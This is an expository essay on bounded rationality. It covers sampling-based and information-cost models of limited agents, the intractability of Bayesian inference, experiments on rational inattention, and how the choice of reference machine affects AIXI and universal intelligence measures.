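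A different approximation predicts different behaviour from the same shortage of computation. In *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2026), Zhu and Griffiths measure computation by the information it uses instead of by samples. Their agent gives new evidence too little weight, by raising its likelihood to a power below 1. Suppose the driver starts with even odds and the evidence favours the bridge by 7 to 3. With a power of one half, the driver's posterior for the bridge is 0.60 instead of 0.70. This driver is underconfident but always takes the bridge, which is more likely to be faster, while the one-sample driver takes the other route 30% of the time.

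When outcomes are very unequal, an agent's choices also depend on how it samples. Vul and colleagues discuss Russian roulette, where one chamber in six holds a bullet. An agent that imagines a single spin will miss the bullet five times out of six, so it will usually play. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, derives a better scheme for agents with few samples. The agent draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times how far its utility is from average. If survival is worth 1, death is worth −1,000 and the average is 0, the agent imagines the bullet 99.5% of the time and refuses to play. The scheme also predicts that people will overestimate how often extreme events happen, which Lieder's experiments found.

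### When approximation is also hard

In the example, every sample is equally hard to draw. But drawing a sample from a posterior can be an intractable problem. Suppose several statements are each true with probability one half, and the evidence is that a 3-SAT formula built from them is true. The posterior then gives equal probability to every assignment that satisfies the formula and none to the others. Any exact sample therefore satisfies the formula, so no fast method can draw one in every case unless P = NP.

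Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that approximation does not in general make Bayesian inference tractable. Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation. A doctor who looks for the most likely combination of illnesses behind a set of symptoms is solving a problem of this kind. Earlier proofs had shown that it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation, or even one whose probability is close to the highest. Finding an explanation whose probability is at least some fixed level is also NP-hard, for any level between 0 and 1. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that calculating posterior probabilities is also intractable in general, both exactly and by sampling.

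These results don't refute resource-rational analysis, because its formula only compares heuristics that the brain can run. But they mean that the best of these heuristics may be far from Bayesian. Anyone who claims that the mind approximates Bayesian inference has to explain why the problems people face are easier than the worst case.

Kwisthout and colleagues recommend making Bayesian inference tractable by restricting the class of problems. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. Finding the most probable explanation is tractable if the network's treewidth is bounded, which means roughly that the diagram is never far from a branching tree. They argue that the sampling programs that seem to work well in psychology do so because researchers run them on problems with some such restriction. Psychologists can then test the restriction as a claim about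 the world or the mind, as in van Rooij's proposal to measure the feature that makes a problem hard.

Liu, whose result on exact choice appeared earlier, also shows that approximation helps little when an agent knows how a signal arises but lacks a table of likelihoods. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the right action has a payoff of 10 and the wrong one a payoff of 1. An agent that always takes the same action gets at least 10% of the best expected payoff after any signal. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than 10% after every signal, even when only two signals are possible. Flipping a coin guarantees 55% on average, and Liu shows that beating this is also hard if a similar conjecture holds.

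Ignoring the signal earns 5.5 on average, which is 55% of what an agent who knew the state would earn. Liu proves that no fast method can guarantee more than 55% of the best achievable average over signals, even if it may occasionally fail. The proof assumes a conjecture that several cryptographic systems depend on. The conjecture implies that no fast method can always tell whether two random programs produce almost the same outputs or almost entirely different ones. Liu uses such programs to generate the signals. If their outputs differ, the signal reveals the state, and if not, it reveals almost nothing. A fast method that reliably did better than 55% could therefore be used to tell whether the outputs differ, which would contradict the conjecture.

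Sampling does work if the number of possible signals is limited. The agent simulates the process many times in each state, counts how often the observed signal comes up, and chooses as if those frequencies were the true likelihoods. For any target below 100%, the agent can get at least that percentage of the best average payoff with high probability. The number of simulations this takes grows in proportion to the number of possible signals.

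These simulations differ from the samples that Vul and colleagues describe. Simulating a signal from a given state takes little computation, but the agent may need a great many simulations. A posterior sample is a state drawn given the observed signal, and one may be enough, though drawing it can take a lot of computation. A simple way to draw one using simulations is to pick a state from the prior, simulate a signal, and repeat with a new pick until the signal matches the observed one. The state that produced the match is an exact posterior sample. If there are ten equally common signals, this takes ten tries on average.

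Suppose each try uses up 0.001 of the stake. With ten signals, a posterior sample uses up 0.01, and the driver should take five samples. With twenty signals, a sample uses up 0.02, and the driver should take one. If the evidence consists of 100 independent yes-or-no observations, each as likely to be yes as no, the method needs about 10<sup>30</sup> tries per sample, so the driver should guess. The amount a sample uses up therefore depends partly on the problem and the method, and a theorist can't simply assume the same amount for every problem.

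### Fitting the limits to the behaviour

Critics object that a theorist can explain any behaviour by choosing suitable limits and costs. Lieder and Griffiths say that ordinary rational models in cognitive science have up to three adjustable parts: the prior, the data and the utility function. Resource-rational analysis adds the available resources and their costs.

Changing the form of the cost can reverse a prediction. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* considers an agent that estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. On average, the agent overestimates small probabilities if the cost is on precision and underestimates them if the cost is on unpredictability. A theorist who could choose the cost after seeing the data could therefore explain either error.

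Modellers can also adjust the environment they assume. In a commentary, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus give examples of poor human memory that a shortage of neurons doesn't explain. Lieder and Griffiths reply that memory may be optimal for the problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way, rather than for memorizing ten-digit numbers. They also argue that a few bad decisions can't refute the theory, because a good heuristic only has to do well on average over a lifetime. Both replies are reasonable, but together they leave few observations that could count against the theory unless someone separately measures the environment and the resources that thinking uses.

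Lieder and Griffiths accept that there is no agreed way to identify the mind's limits, and say that theorists must ground each assumed limit in evidence or test it. Psychologists can time simple mental operations, for instance, or take limits from a model of the whole mind that they have already tested on other tasks. Theorists can also estimate the price of a sample from one set of choices and use it to predict another. Suppose someone takes one sample in decisions like the driver's when $1 is at stake. If this is optimal, a sample costs between about 1.7 and 8 cents. When $10 is at stake, the same price is at most 0.8% of the stake, so the person should take at least five samples. If the person still takes one, no fixed price would make both choices optimal.

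This kind of test has had some success. Lieder's model of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number the person already had in mind, treats an estimate as a series of small adjustments that each take time. The model predicted that the bias would grow when taking time was penalized more heavily and shrink when errors were, and two experiments confirmed this. Lieder and colleagues also had a computer search for the best way to choose between gambles when looking at each payoff carries a penalty. The search found a form of satisficing that psychologists had not described, which checks only each gamble's most likely outcome. In a later experiment, people often used this heuristic in the environments where it was optimal.

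A resource-rational analysis can also find that people fall short. In the gambling tasks, people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. In experiments on judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people tend to gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. These are failures relative to the limits the researchers assumed, and a theorist could still remove them by assuming a different limit. Lieder and Griffiths treat optimality as a way to find good hypotheses about the mind. They agree that its successes can show it is useful but can't prove that people are resource-rational.

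### Starting from the more rational model

If optimality is only a device, there should be a reason to use it. The philosopher Thomas Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) is a main source for bounded rational analysis. Practitioners begin with an agent that has as few limits as possible, look for places where people do worse than this agent, and use these errors to work out which limit to add. Fleig-Goldstein, in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (2026), asks why one should begin with this agent and not a very limited one.

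Fleig-Goldstein answers that models with fewer limits are easier to refute. For example, one clear error would show that people don't always update their beliefs perfectly, but no number of correct answers could show that they do, because the next problem might be too complicated. A scientist who assumes perfection until an error appears will therefore end up with the right answer either way, while one who assumes imperfection from the start will never discover the mistake if people are in fact perfect.

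The same reasoning applies to adding limits one at a time. The claim that a person has exactly these limits has two parts. The first, that the person has at least these limits, can be verified because a hard enough task will reveal each one. The second, that the person has no others, can be refuted because a further limit will eventually make the person do worse than the model allows. Fitting a curve works the same way. If the true curve is quadratic, enough precise data will rule out a straight line, but no data will rule out a cubic with a very small extra term. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that a scientist who always prefers the model with the fewest limits among those that fit the data will eventually reach the truth and then never abandon it.

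Fleig-Goldstein openly makes resource-rationality unfalsifiable. Anything in a person's psychology that impairs performance counts as a limit, so everyone is doing the best they can given their limits. The listed limits include taking too few samples for the resources available, which Vul and colleagues would call a mistake. Researchers can still test which limits a person has. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory explains everything, as long as nobody then cites the theory as evidence that people are rational.

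The argument also covers only some of the choices a resource-rational theorist has to make. One agent counts as more rational than another only if its limits are a proper subset of the other's. An agent with little memory and an agent with little energy for computation are not comparable, so the argument gives no reason to try either model before the other. It also doesn't rank a penalty of 0.01 per sample against a penalty of 0.02, or a penalty for precision against a penalty for unpredictability, since none of these is a subset of another. To refute the claim that a person has only a certain set of limits, a scientist must know the best performance those limits allow, which can be as hard to work out as any other bounded optimum.

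## Paying for information

A penalty per sample depends on how the agent draws its samples. Rational inattention, a theory the economist Christopher Sims developed in papers of 1998 and 2003, instead penalizes information and does not specify how the agent gets it. The agent can learn anything about its situation before acting, but the penalty grows the more closely its action depends on the facts. Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and their co-authors put a similar penalty on an agent's search for a good action, aiming to design artificial agents.

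### Entropy and mutual information

Both theories use measures that come from Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The entropy of a probability distribution is a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{x}p(x)\ln p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a fair coin it is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which equals one bit.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that initially thinks two states of the world are equally likely. After seeing a signal, it gives the first state a probability of 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.4 otherwise. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 in the first case and to 0.673 in the second, so the average reduction is 0.063. The standard version of rational inattention subtracts a fixed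 amount from the agent's expected utility for each unit of this reduction.

Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x}p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

*D* is zero if *p* and *q* are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose *q* is how often an agent takes each action overall, and *p* is how often it does so in one state. The average of *D* over all states is then the mutual information between state and action. An agent that behaves the same way in every state therefore incurs no penalty.

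### Deriving the choice rule

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that starts with a reference distribution *p*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that it would take each action without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to *p*, and the agent pays a price λ for each unit of relative entropy between the two. It maximizes

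$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\lambda\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

To find the best *p*, define

$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}$$

Substituting *p*\* into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Only the second term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *p*\* and negative otherwise. The agent should therefore choose each action with probability proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) × *e*<sup>*U*(*a*)/λ</sup>. As λ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and as λ rises, its choices approach the reference distribution. Some researchers also use this rule to model human error.

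Suppose one action has utility 1 and another has utility 0, the price is 1, and the reference distribution gives each action a probability of one half. The agent picks the better action with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.731. This takes 0.111 units of information, so the net result is 0.620. Picking the better action every time would take 0.693 units and leave 0.307, which is worse than the 0.5 the agent would get without deliberating.

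Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, and neither does multiplying the utilities and the price by the same number. But changing the utilities to 2 and 0 at the same price raises the probability of choosing the better action from 0.731 to 0.881, even though the ranking of the actions stays the same.

### Listing an action twice

Now suppose someone lists the worse action twice, and the reference distribution is uniform over the three entries. The probability of picking the better action falls to *e*/(*e* + 2), or 0.576. The agent has the same options as before, but it makes many more mistakes. Listing an action twice has no effect on the mistakes if the two copies split the original's weight. With reference probabilities of 1/2 for the better action and 1/4 for each copy of the worse one, the agent again picks the better action with probability 0.731.

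Ortega and colleagues prove a general version of this. Splitting an action into finer alternatives changes nothing if their reference weights add up to the original action's weight and their combined value, given by λ ln *Z*, equals the original action's value. The rule is therefore invariant to how finely the actions are described, but only if the reference distribution already reflects which entries belong together. Quantilizers also have this weakness of depending on the reference distribution.

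In rational inattention, the agent chooses the reference distribution too. Let μ(*s*) be the prior probability of state *s*. The average relative entropy over the states is lowest when the reference distribution equals the agent's own overall frequency of taking each action, and this minimum is the mutual information. As Matějka and McKay show in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the agent then follows a generalized version of the logit model, a standard formula for choice probabilities in economics:

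$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar p(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \bar p(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\lambda}},\qquad \bar p(a)=\sum_s\mu(s)\,p(a\mid s)$$

If the agent knows from the start which action is better, it now takes that action every time and acquires no information. Suppose instead that it is unsure because there are two equally likely states, and a different action is worth 1 in each. The agent takes each action half the time overall and is right with probability 0.731. If one of the actions is listed twice, the agent still takes the original or the copy half the time in total, and it is still right with probability 0.731. In general, the agent gains nothing by distinguishing two identical actions, because treating them as one leaves every payoff the same and can never increase the mutual information.

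The theorist no longer has to choose a reference distribution over actions, but does have to choose prior probabilities for the states. If the first state has a probability of 0.6, the agent takes the first action about 72% of the time, and whichever action it takes is still right with probability 0.731. If the first state has a probability of 0.8, the agent takes the first action without looking, because 0.8 is already above the 0.731 certainty it would gather information to reach.

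### Merging states that pay the same

States of the world can be duplicates too. Caplin and colleagues consider a problem with three states, where one action pays 1 in the first two states and the other pays 1 in the third. Each action pays the same in the first state as in the second. They propose that the agent should therefore act the same way in both states, and that its behaviour shouldn't change if the theorist merges them into one. They call this condition invariance under compression.

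They prove that Shannon's is the only cost with this property in a large class. For each cost in the class there is some strictly convex function *T* of the agent's beliefs, and the agent pays for the average increase in *T*:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{\gamma}Q(\gamma)\,T(\gamma)-T(\mu)$$

Here μ is the prior, γ is a belief the agent may end up with, and *Q*(γ) is the probability of ending up with it. Shannon's cost is the case where *T* is −λ*H*, with *H* the entropy and λ the price. The proof first shows that relabelling the states can't change the cost, and then that *T* must be a sum of separate terms, one for each state. Finally, moving probability between two states with the same payoffs must leave choices unchanged. This gives an equation for the slope of each term, which only the logarithm in Shannon's formula solves. The only unknown left is λ, which can be determined from one observed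 choice in which the agent paid attention.

In a later version, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) use two axioms to single out Shannon's cost. One requires that only payoffs matter, as in the example. The other requires that when the prior changes slightly, the agent reaches the same beliefs as before but with different frequencies. The agent that was right with probability 0.731 at priors of both 0.5 and 0.6 satisfies this axiom.

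A good argument for invariance under compression as an ideal is that a well-designed machine with a limited capacity for information wouldn't use any of it on distinctions that don't affect its payoffs. The condition also removes a modelling choice, because it doesn't matter how finely the theorist divides up the states. But it assumes that the agent can learn the useful fact without learning anything else. Someone who wants to know only whether an urn holds more red balls than blue may have to count them.

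### States that are hard to tell apart

Shannon's cost treats every pair of states as equally easy to distinguish. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, quote an example from a review of rational inattention, in which telling 10°C from 20°C takes one bit, just as telling 1°C from 2°C does. The same assumption implies that someone judging whether most of 100 dots on a screen are blue will be equally accurate with 51 blue dots and with 99.

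Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed an information cost that makes similar states harder to distinguish. They divide the states into overlapping neighbourhoods and assign a cost to the information the agent gains within each one (Dean 2022, *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*). Suppose each neighbourhood is a pair of adjacent numbers of blue dots, and the agent's chance of answering "blue" rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the number increases. If the whole rise happens between two adjacent numbers, the agent needs 0.193 units of information about that pair. If the rise is spread evenly over ten steps, the agent needs only about 0.021 units in total for all ten pairs. The agent therefore does better by changing its answer gradually, and makes most of its mistakes near the middle.

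Pomatto and colleagues start from different axioms. Two signals that carry the same information must cost the same. The cost of two independent signals must be the sum of their separate costs, and a signal that arrives only half the time must cost half as much. With a technical condition on continuity, these axioms imply that

$$C=\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,D(\mu_i\,\|\,\mu_j)$$

where μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the distribution of signals in state *i*, and β<sub>*ij*</sub> measures how hard it is to rule out state *j* when *i* is true. For states on a numerical scale, two further axioms make β<sub>*ij*</sub> proportional to 1/(*i* − *j*)², so a pair of states half as far apart has a β four times as large. Changing the units of the scale is harmless, because it changes every β by the same factor. Measuring the states on a logarithmic scale does make a difference, because it changes which pairs are close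 together. Unlike Shannon's cost, this one therefore depends on how the theorist measures the states.

The two approaches give very different costs for repeated observations. Pomatto and colleagues imagine a coin that is equally likely to favour heads 80% of the time or tails 80% of the time. Shannon's cost for one flip is 0.193 units of information. Its cost for any number of flips is at most 0.693 units, the entropy of the agent's initial belief about the coin, so a thousand flips cost less than four times as much as one. Under the rival axioms, they cost exactly a thousand times as much. Shannon's cost also depends on what the agent already believes, so the same flip costs only 0.008 units if the agent is 99% sure which way the coin leans.

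Both answers can be right because they concern different activities. Pomatto and colleagues compare a newspaper, which has to gather information, with a reader, who only has to process it. Gathering a thousand survey responses takes about a thousand times as much work as gathering one, but a reader who wants to know which candidate is ahead can ignore most of the detail in the responses. The choice between the two cost functions is therefore partly a factual question about whether the agent gathers information or only processes it.

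The choice of information cost can also change what a theory predicts about a whole economy. Pomatto and colleagues cite work by Stephen Morris and Ming Yang on situations such as bank runs, where each person wants to act as the others do. If people's choices change gradually as the state changes, there is only one equilibrium, but if choices can jump, there may be several. The rival cost rules out jumps when nearby states are hard to distinguish, while Shannon's cost allows them.

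### Experiments with red and blue balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested Shannon's cost with students at New York University and Columbia. Each student saw 100 balls on a screen, each red or blue, and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could avoid mistakes by counting. The students knew the probability of each number of red balls, and they faced each problem 50 to 75 times with the balls rearranged. The table shows the four experiments.

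| What varied | Students | Prediction with Shannon's cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a third option was available | 28 | A new option can make an old one more popular | Students took the old option 56% of the time instead of 28% when it was the best one |
| Reward for a right answer | 52 | Accuracy rises from 67% to almost 100% | Accuracy rose from 67% to 75% |
| Prior probability of each state | 54 | Beliefs when acting stay the same | Beliefs differed noticeably in one of six comparisons |
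| Number of red balls | 23 | Accuracy is the same for every number | Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points per ball away from 50 |

The first experiment shows that people adjust their attention to what is at stake. A safe option paid 50 points regardless of the number of red balls. A second option paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Looking closely was hardly worthwhile until the researchers added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Students then had a reason to find out the number, and when it was 51 they chose the second option twice as often. If people had random tastes, or a fixed amount of perceptual noise, an extra option could never make an existing one more popular.

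In the second experiment, a right answer was worth 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Under Shannon's cost, the odds of a right answer worth *x* points are *e*<sup>*x*/λ</sup>, where λ is the price of a unit of information in points. Students were right 67% of the time for 5 points, which implies a price of about 7. At that price, they should have made almost no mistakes for 95 points, but they were right only 75% of the time, which implies a price of about 86. An observer who assumed a fixed price would therefore get very different estimates of it from different rewards.

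Dean and Neligh note that averaging over people with different prices for information could produce some of this pattern, so they also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than Shannon's cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. The rest fit the prediction or were too imprecise to reject it. But 81% of the students showed no significant violation of a much weaker theory, in which people weigh the benefits of information against *some* cost. For this experiment, that theory requires only that students answer better than chance and become no less accurate as the reward rises.

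A hard limit on information doesn't explain the results either. In one version of Sims's theory, information is free up to a fixed capacity and unavailable beyond it, so a higher reward can't improve accuracy. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) develops a general test for models of this kind and applies it to existing experiments. People's attention often increased with rewards in ways that no fixed capacity would allow, though not in every perceptual task. On this evidence, models with a fixed capacity usually underestimate how much people respond to incentives, while models with a constant price greatly overestimate it.

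Shannon's cost does best in the third experiment. Students who kept looking when the prior changed generally acted on the same beliefs as before. But those who should have stopped looking often continued. Only about 30% of them took the favoured action every time, compared with at most 13% of those who should have kept looking.

The fourth experiment tests invariance under compression directly and finds that it clearly fails. The payoffs depended only on whether the number was above 50, but students made more mistakes when it was close to that boundary. When Dean fits the second and fourth experiments together, a standard measure of poor fit, which penalizes extra parameters, falls from 1,689 with Shannon's cost to 738 with neighbourhoods. It falls to 421 if the formula for entropy within each neighbourhood can vary too.

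The better-fitting formulas are not yet stable across experiments, though. One of them raises mutual information to a power, and the best-fitting power is 4.2 for the experiment on rewards but 0.9 for the one on the number of balls, where the formula is combined with neighbourhoods. The 0.9 is weak evidence about how people respond to rewards, because the rewards in that experiment never changed. Even so, nobody could safely use the formula fitted to one experiment to predict the other.

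### Problems for the wider class

Replacing entropy with another function *T* may not be enough to explain how people behave. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people could count coloured balls in a grid or rely on a signal from a peer. With any cost function in Caplin and colleagues' class, it makes no sense to put effort into counting and then follow the peer. But of the participants who switched their guesses, 53.1% spent substantial time on the counting task in the first five rounds, and 36.1% did so in the last five. They may have started to count, found no clear answer and given up.

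The paper suggests that a broader family of costs could allow for this, such as the one in *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025), which includes Shannon's cost and the class with a general *T*. Another generalization, in *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), lets people's responsiveness to incentives vary with the size of the incentive, whereas Shannon's cost holds it constant. Each extension lets the theory fit more behaviour but also requires the theorist to make more modelling choices.

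Outside the laboratory, researchers may struggle to estimate even a single price. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses 137 postings that offer paid tasks. It estimates the price of information at 0.0033 when a posting describes both the task and the workload specifically, and at 0.0134 when it describes neither specifically. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 95% confidence interval for every type of posting includes zero and extends to dozens of times the estimate or more. The data therefore can't show that the prices differ.

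Economists also have a practical reason to keep using Shannon's cost. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) points out that other costs can avoid invariance under compression, but that those available at the time were harder to work with. Ease of use is a fair reason to adopt Shannon's cost as a first approximation, especially where no states are more alike than others, but it does not support conclusions that depend on the invariance.

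### The work of finding the rule

All of these theories subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for acquiring information, but none subtracts one for computation. An agent with consistent probabilities would pay nothing to learn Savage's digit of π, because it would already be certain of the digit.

The optimal rule can also take a lot of computation to find. The choice probabilities in each state depend on how often the agent takes each action overall, which in turn depends on the choice probabilities. A standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a guess at the overall frequencies, calculates the choice probabilities, uses them to update the frequencies, and repeats. This works well for a short list of actions. But applied directly, the method has to go through every possible action in every round, which is impractical for an agent that makes many decisions at once, like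 Camara's investor.

Ortega and colleagues avoid calculating the rule by sampling from it. The agent draws an action from the reference distribution and accepts it with probability

$$e^{(U(a)-U^*)/\lambda}$$

where *U*\* is the highest possible utility. Otherwise it draws again. In the example with utilities of 1 and 0, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 37% of the time, which gives exactly the right probabilities after an average of 1.46 draws. This is a form of satisficing with a random standard for what is good enough. The agent never has to look at the whole list, but it does have to know the highest utility.

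In their theory, the information charge grows only with the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so a small charge can correspond to a very large number of draws. For example, if only one assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, singling it out from a uniform reference distribution takes 100 bits, but finding it by random draws takes about 10<sup>30</sup> tries on average. The charge would be the same 100 bits for an agent that could read the answer in a book.

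People may not find the optimal rule either, even for simple tasks. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they would pay to make an attention task easier. People offered more when they could earn more for accuracy, but their offers rose less than they would have if people had correctly judged how much effort attention took. Experience and feedback didn't reliably remove the error.

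Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress of deciding how long to decide by supposing that the agent only tries to maximize utility and runs out of resources at some unpredictable point. The agent then looks to an outside observer as if it had been maximizing utility minus a cost. But not every interrupted search leads to their choice rule. Suppose an agent looks at ten random options before its time runs out and takes the best of them. Its choices depend only on the order of the utilities, so doubling the difference between the best option and the next doesn't change how likely it is to choose either. Under the rule with a fixed price, doubling that difference would make the agent more likely to choose the best option.

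## Ideal learners, reference machines and classes of rivals

Rational inattention assumes that the agent starts with prior probabilities for a known list of states. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that needs no such list because it considers every environment a computer could simulate. No machine could run AIXI, but defining it requires far fewer modelling choices. The main remaining choice is the reference machine, the universal computer that determines which environments count as simple.

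### Simplicity and its constant

A universal computer *U* can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print it:

$$K_U(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, but a record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about a million bits long.

Program lengths differ between languages, but only by a limited amount. Suppose someone can write an interpreter for machine *V* in 1,000 bits on machine *U*. Putting the interpreter in front of *V*'s shortest program for *x* gives a program for *U*, so *K<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) is at most *K<sub>V</sub>*(*x*) + 1,000. The same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter. The invariance theorem, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives it, is that for any two universal machines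 there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes the usual practice of leaving the machine out of the notation for this reason. The theorem doesn't determine which of two strings is simpler if their complexities differ by less than the constant.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed feeding random bits to a universal machine and taking the probability that its output starts with *x* as the prior probability of *x*. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple sequences get most of the probability. If a computer program generates the true sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. In sequence prediction, a poor choice of machine therefore adds only a finite number of mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

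### From prediction to action

AIXI combines Solomonoff's prior with planning. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It gives each environment ν a prior weight of 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup> and updates the weights as it learns. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the formula for choosing an action. AIXI works backwards from the end of its lifetime, averaging over what it might observe after each action and picking the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

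Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence. Let *V*(π, ν) be the average reward that a policy π earns in environment ν, with earlier rewards counting for more. The policy's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V(\pi,\nu)$$

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as long as the score and the agent use the same reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. However, no program can compute it exactly, and brute-force approximations would need rapidly growing amounts of computation for small gains.

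The invariance theorem doesn't protect AIXI the way it protects a predictor. A predictor that gives a hypothesis a thousand times too much weight soon corrects itself, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent learns only about the actions it takes. If it wrongly expects an action to be disastrous, it may never take that action and so never correct the mistake.

### Machines that make AIXI fail

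Leike and Hutter (2015) proved theorems about this weakness in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy the theorist chooses. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, the left paying 0.1 on every pull and the right paying 0.9, and the dogma is "always pull left". The theorist adds a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts while the agent pulls left, but never pays again once the agent pulls right. The theorist gives this environment 20 times the weight of the ordinary prior.

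As long as AIXI pulls left, both parts of its prior predict the same observations, so the ratio of 20 to 1 never changes. Pulling right is worth nothing with probability 20/21 and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/21, or about 0.048. AIXI therefore keeps pulling left as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.05 from the left arm, and it learns that arm's reward correctly without ever learning the right arm's.

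The new prior is still universal, because mixing any computable environment into a universal prior gives another universal prior. The two machines are also very close by the usual measure. On Leike and Hutter's count, the dogmatic machine needs only 5 extra bits to run any program written for the original. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the original needs little more than a description of the dogma, which is short for "always pull left". A constant of 5 bits hardly affects compression, but here it makes the agent lose eight-ninths of its reward.

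Their "indifference" prior applies when AIXI maximizes reward over only a fixed number of steps, *m*. The new machine uses the first *m* bits of every program as a mask that determines which of the agent's actions to flip before passing them to the original machine. With one step and two actions, every program of the original machine becomes two programs of equal length, one that responds to the agent's action and one that responds to its opposite. The two cancel out, so both actions have the same expected reward. With *m* steps there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> equally likely masks, and every policy is optimal. This construction is less worrying than the dogmatic one, because its interpreter is *m* bits long and it stops working if the agent's lifetime increases. Solomonoff's predictor has the same weakness, since a guarantee of at most *K*(*x*) errors allows all of the first *m* predictions to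 be wrong if *K*(*x*) is larger than *m*.

Limiting computation doesn't avoid the problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited running time and program length, from taking any action.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

If the agent and the intelligence measure use different machines, AIXI's score can fall almost to the minimum. A theorist can give AIXI a dogma that makes it follow a terrible policy, then score it on the original machine. The theorist can also change only the measure. If AIXI's first action is *a*, the theorist adds an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is *a* and 1 forever otherwise, and gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

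Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even on AIXI's own machine, an agent can come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first *k* actions in a table, because later rewards count for little. The score therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that reasons from one that looks up stored actions.

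Pareto optimality is a standard that uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal with any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is. The standard is therefore exactly invariant to the choice of machine, but only because it excludes nothing. To see why every policy qualifies, suppose a rival seems to dominate a policy π. The two must act differently after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't dominate π.

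### More exploration, fewer traps

The damage depends on how far ahead the agent looks and on whether it can recover from mistakes. If AIXI cares only about its next reward, it predicts sequences well whatever the reference machine, because the threat of hell later on can't deter it. Leike and Hutter also cite a result that a Bayesian agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible if the agent looks further and further ahead and the environment has a finite number of states, all of which remain reachable.

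Forced exploration helps in general. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp sometimes explores even when exploring looks unfavourable under its prior. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero, whichever reference machine is used. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever acting well, and recommends exploration methods such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one.

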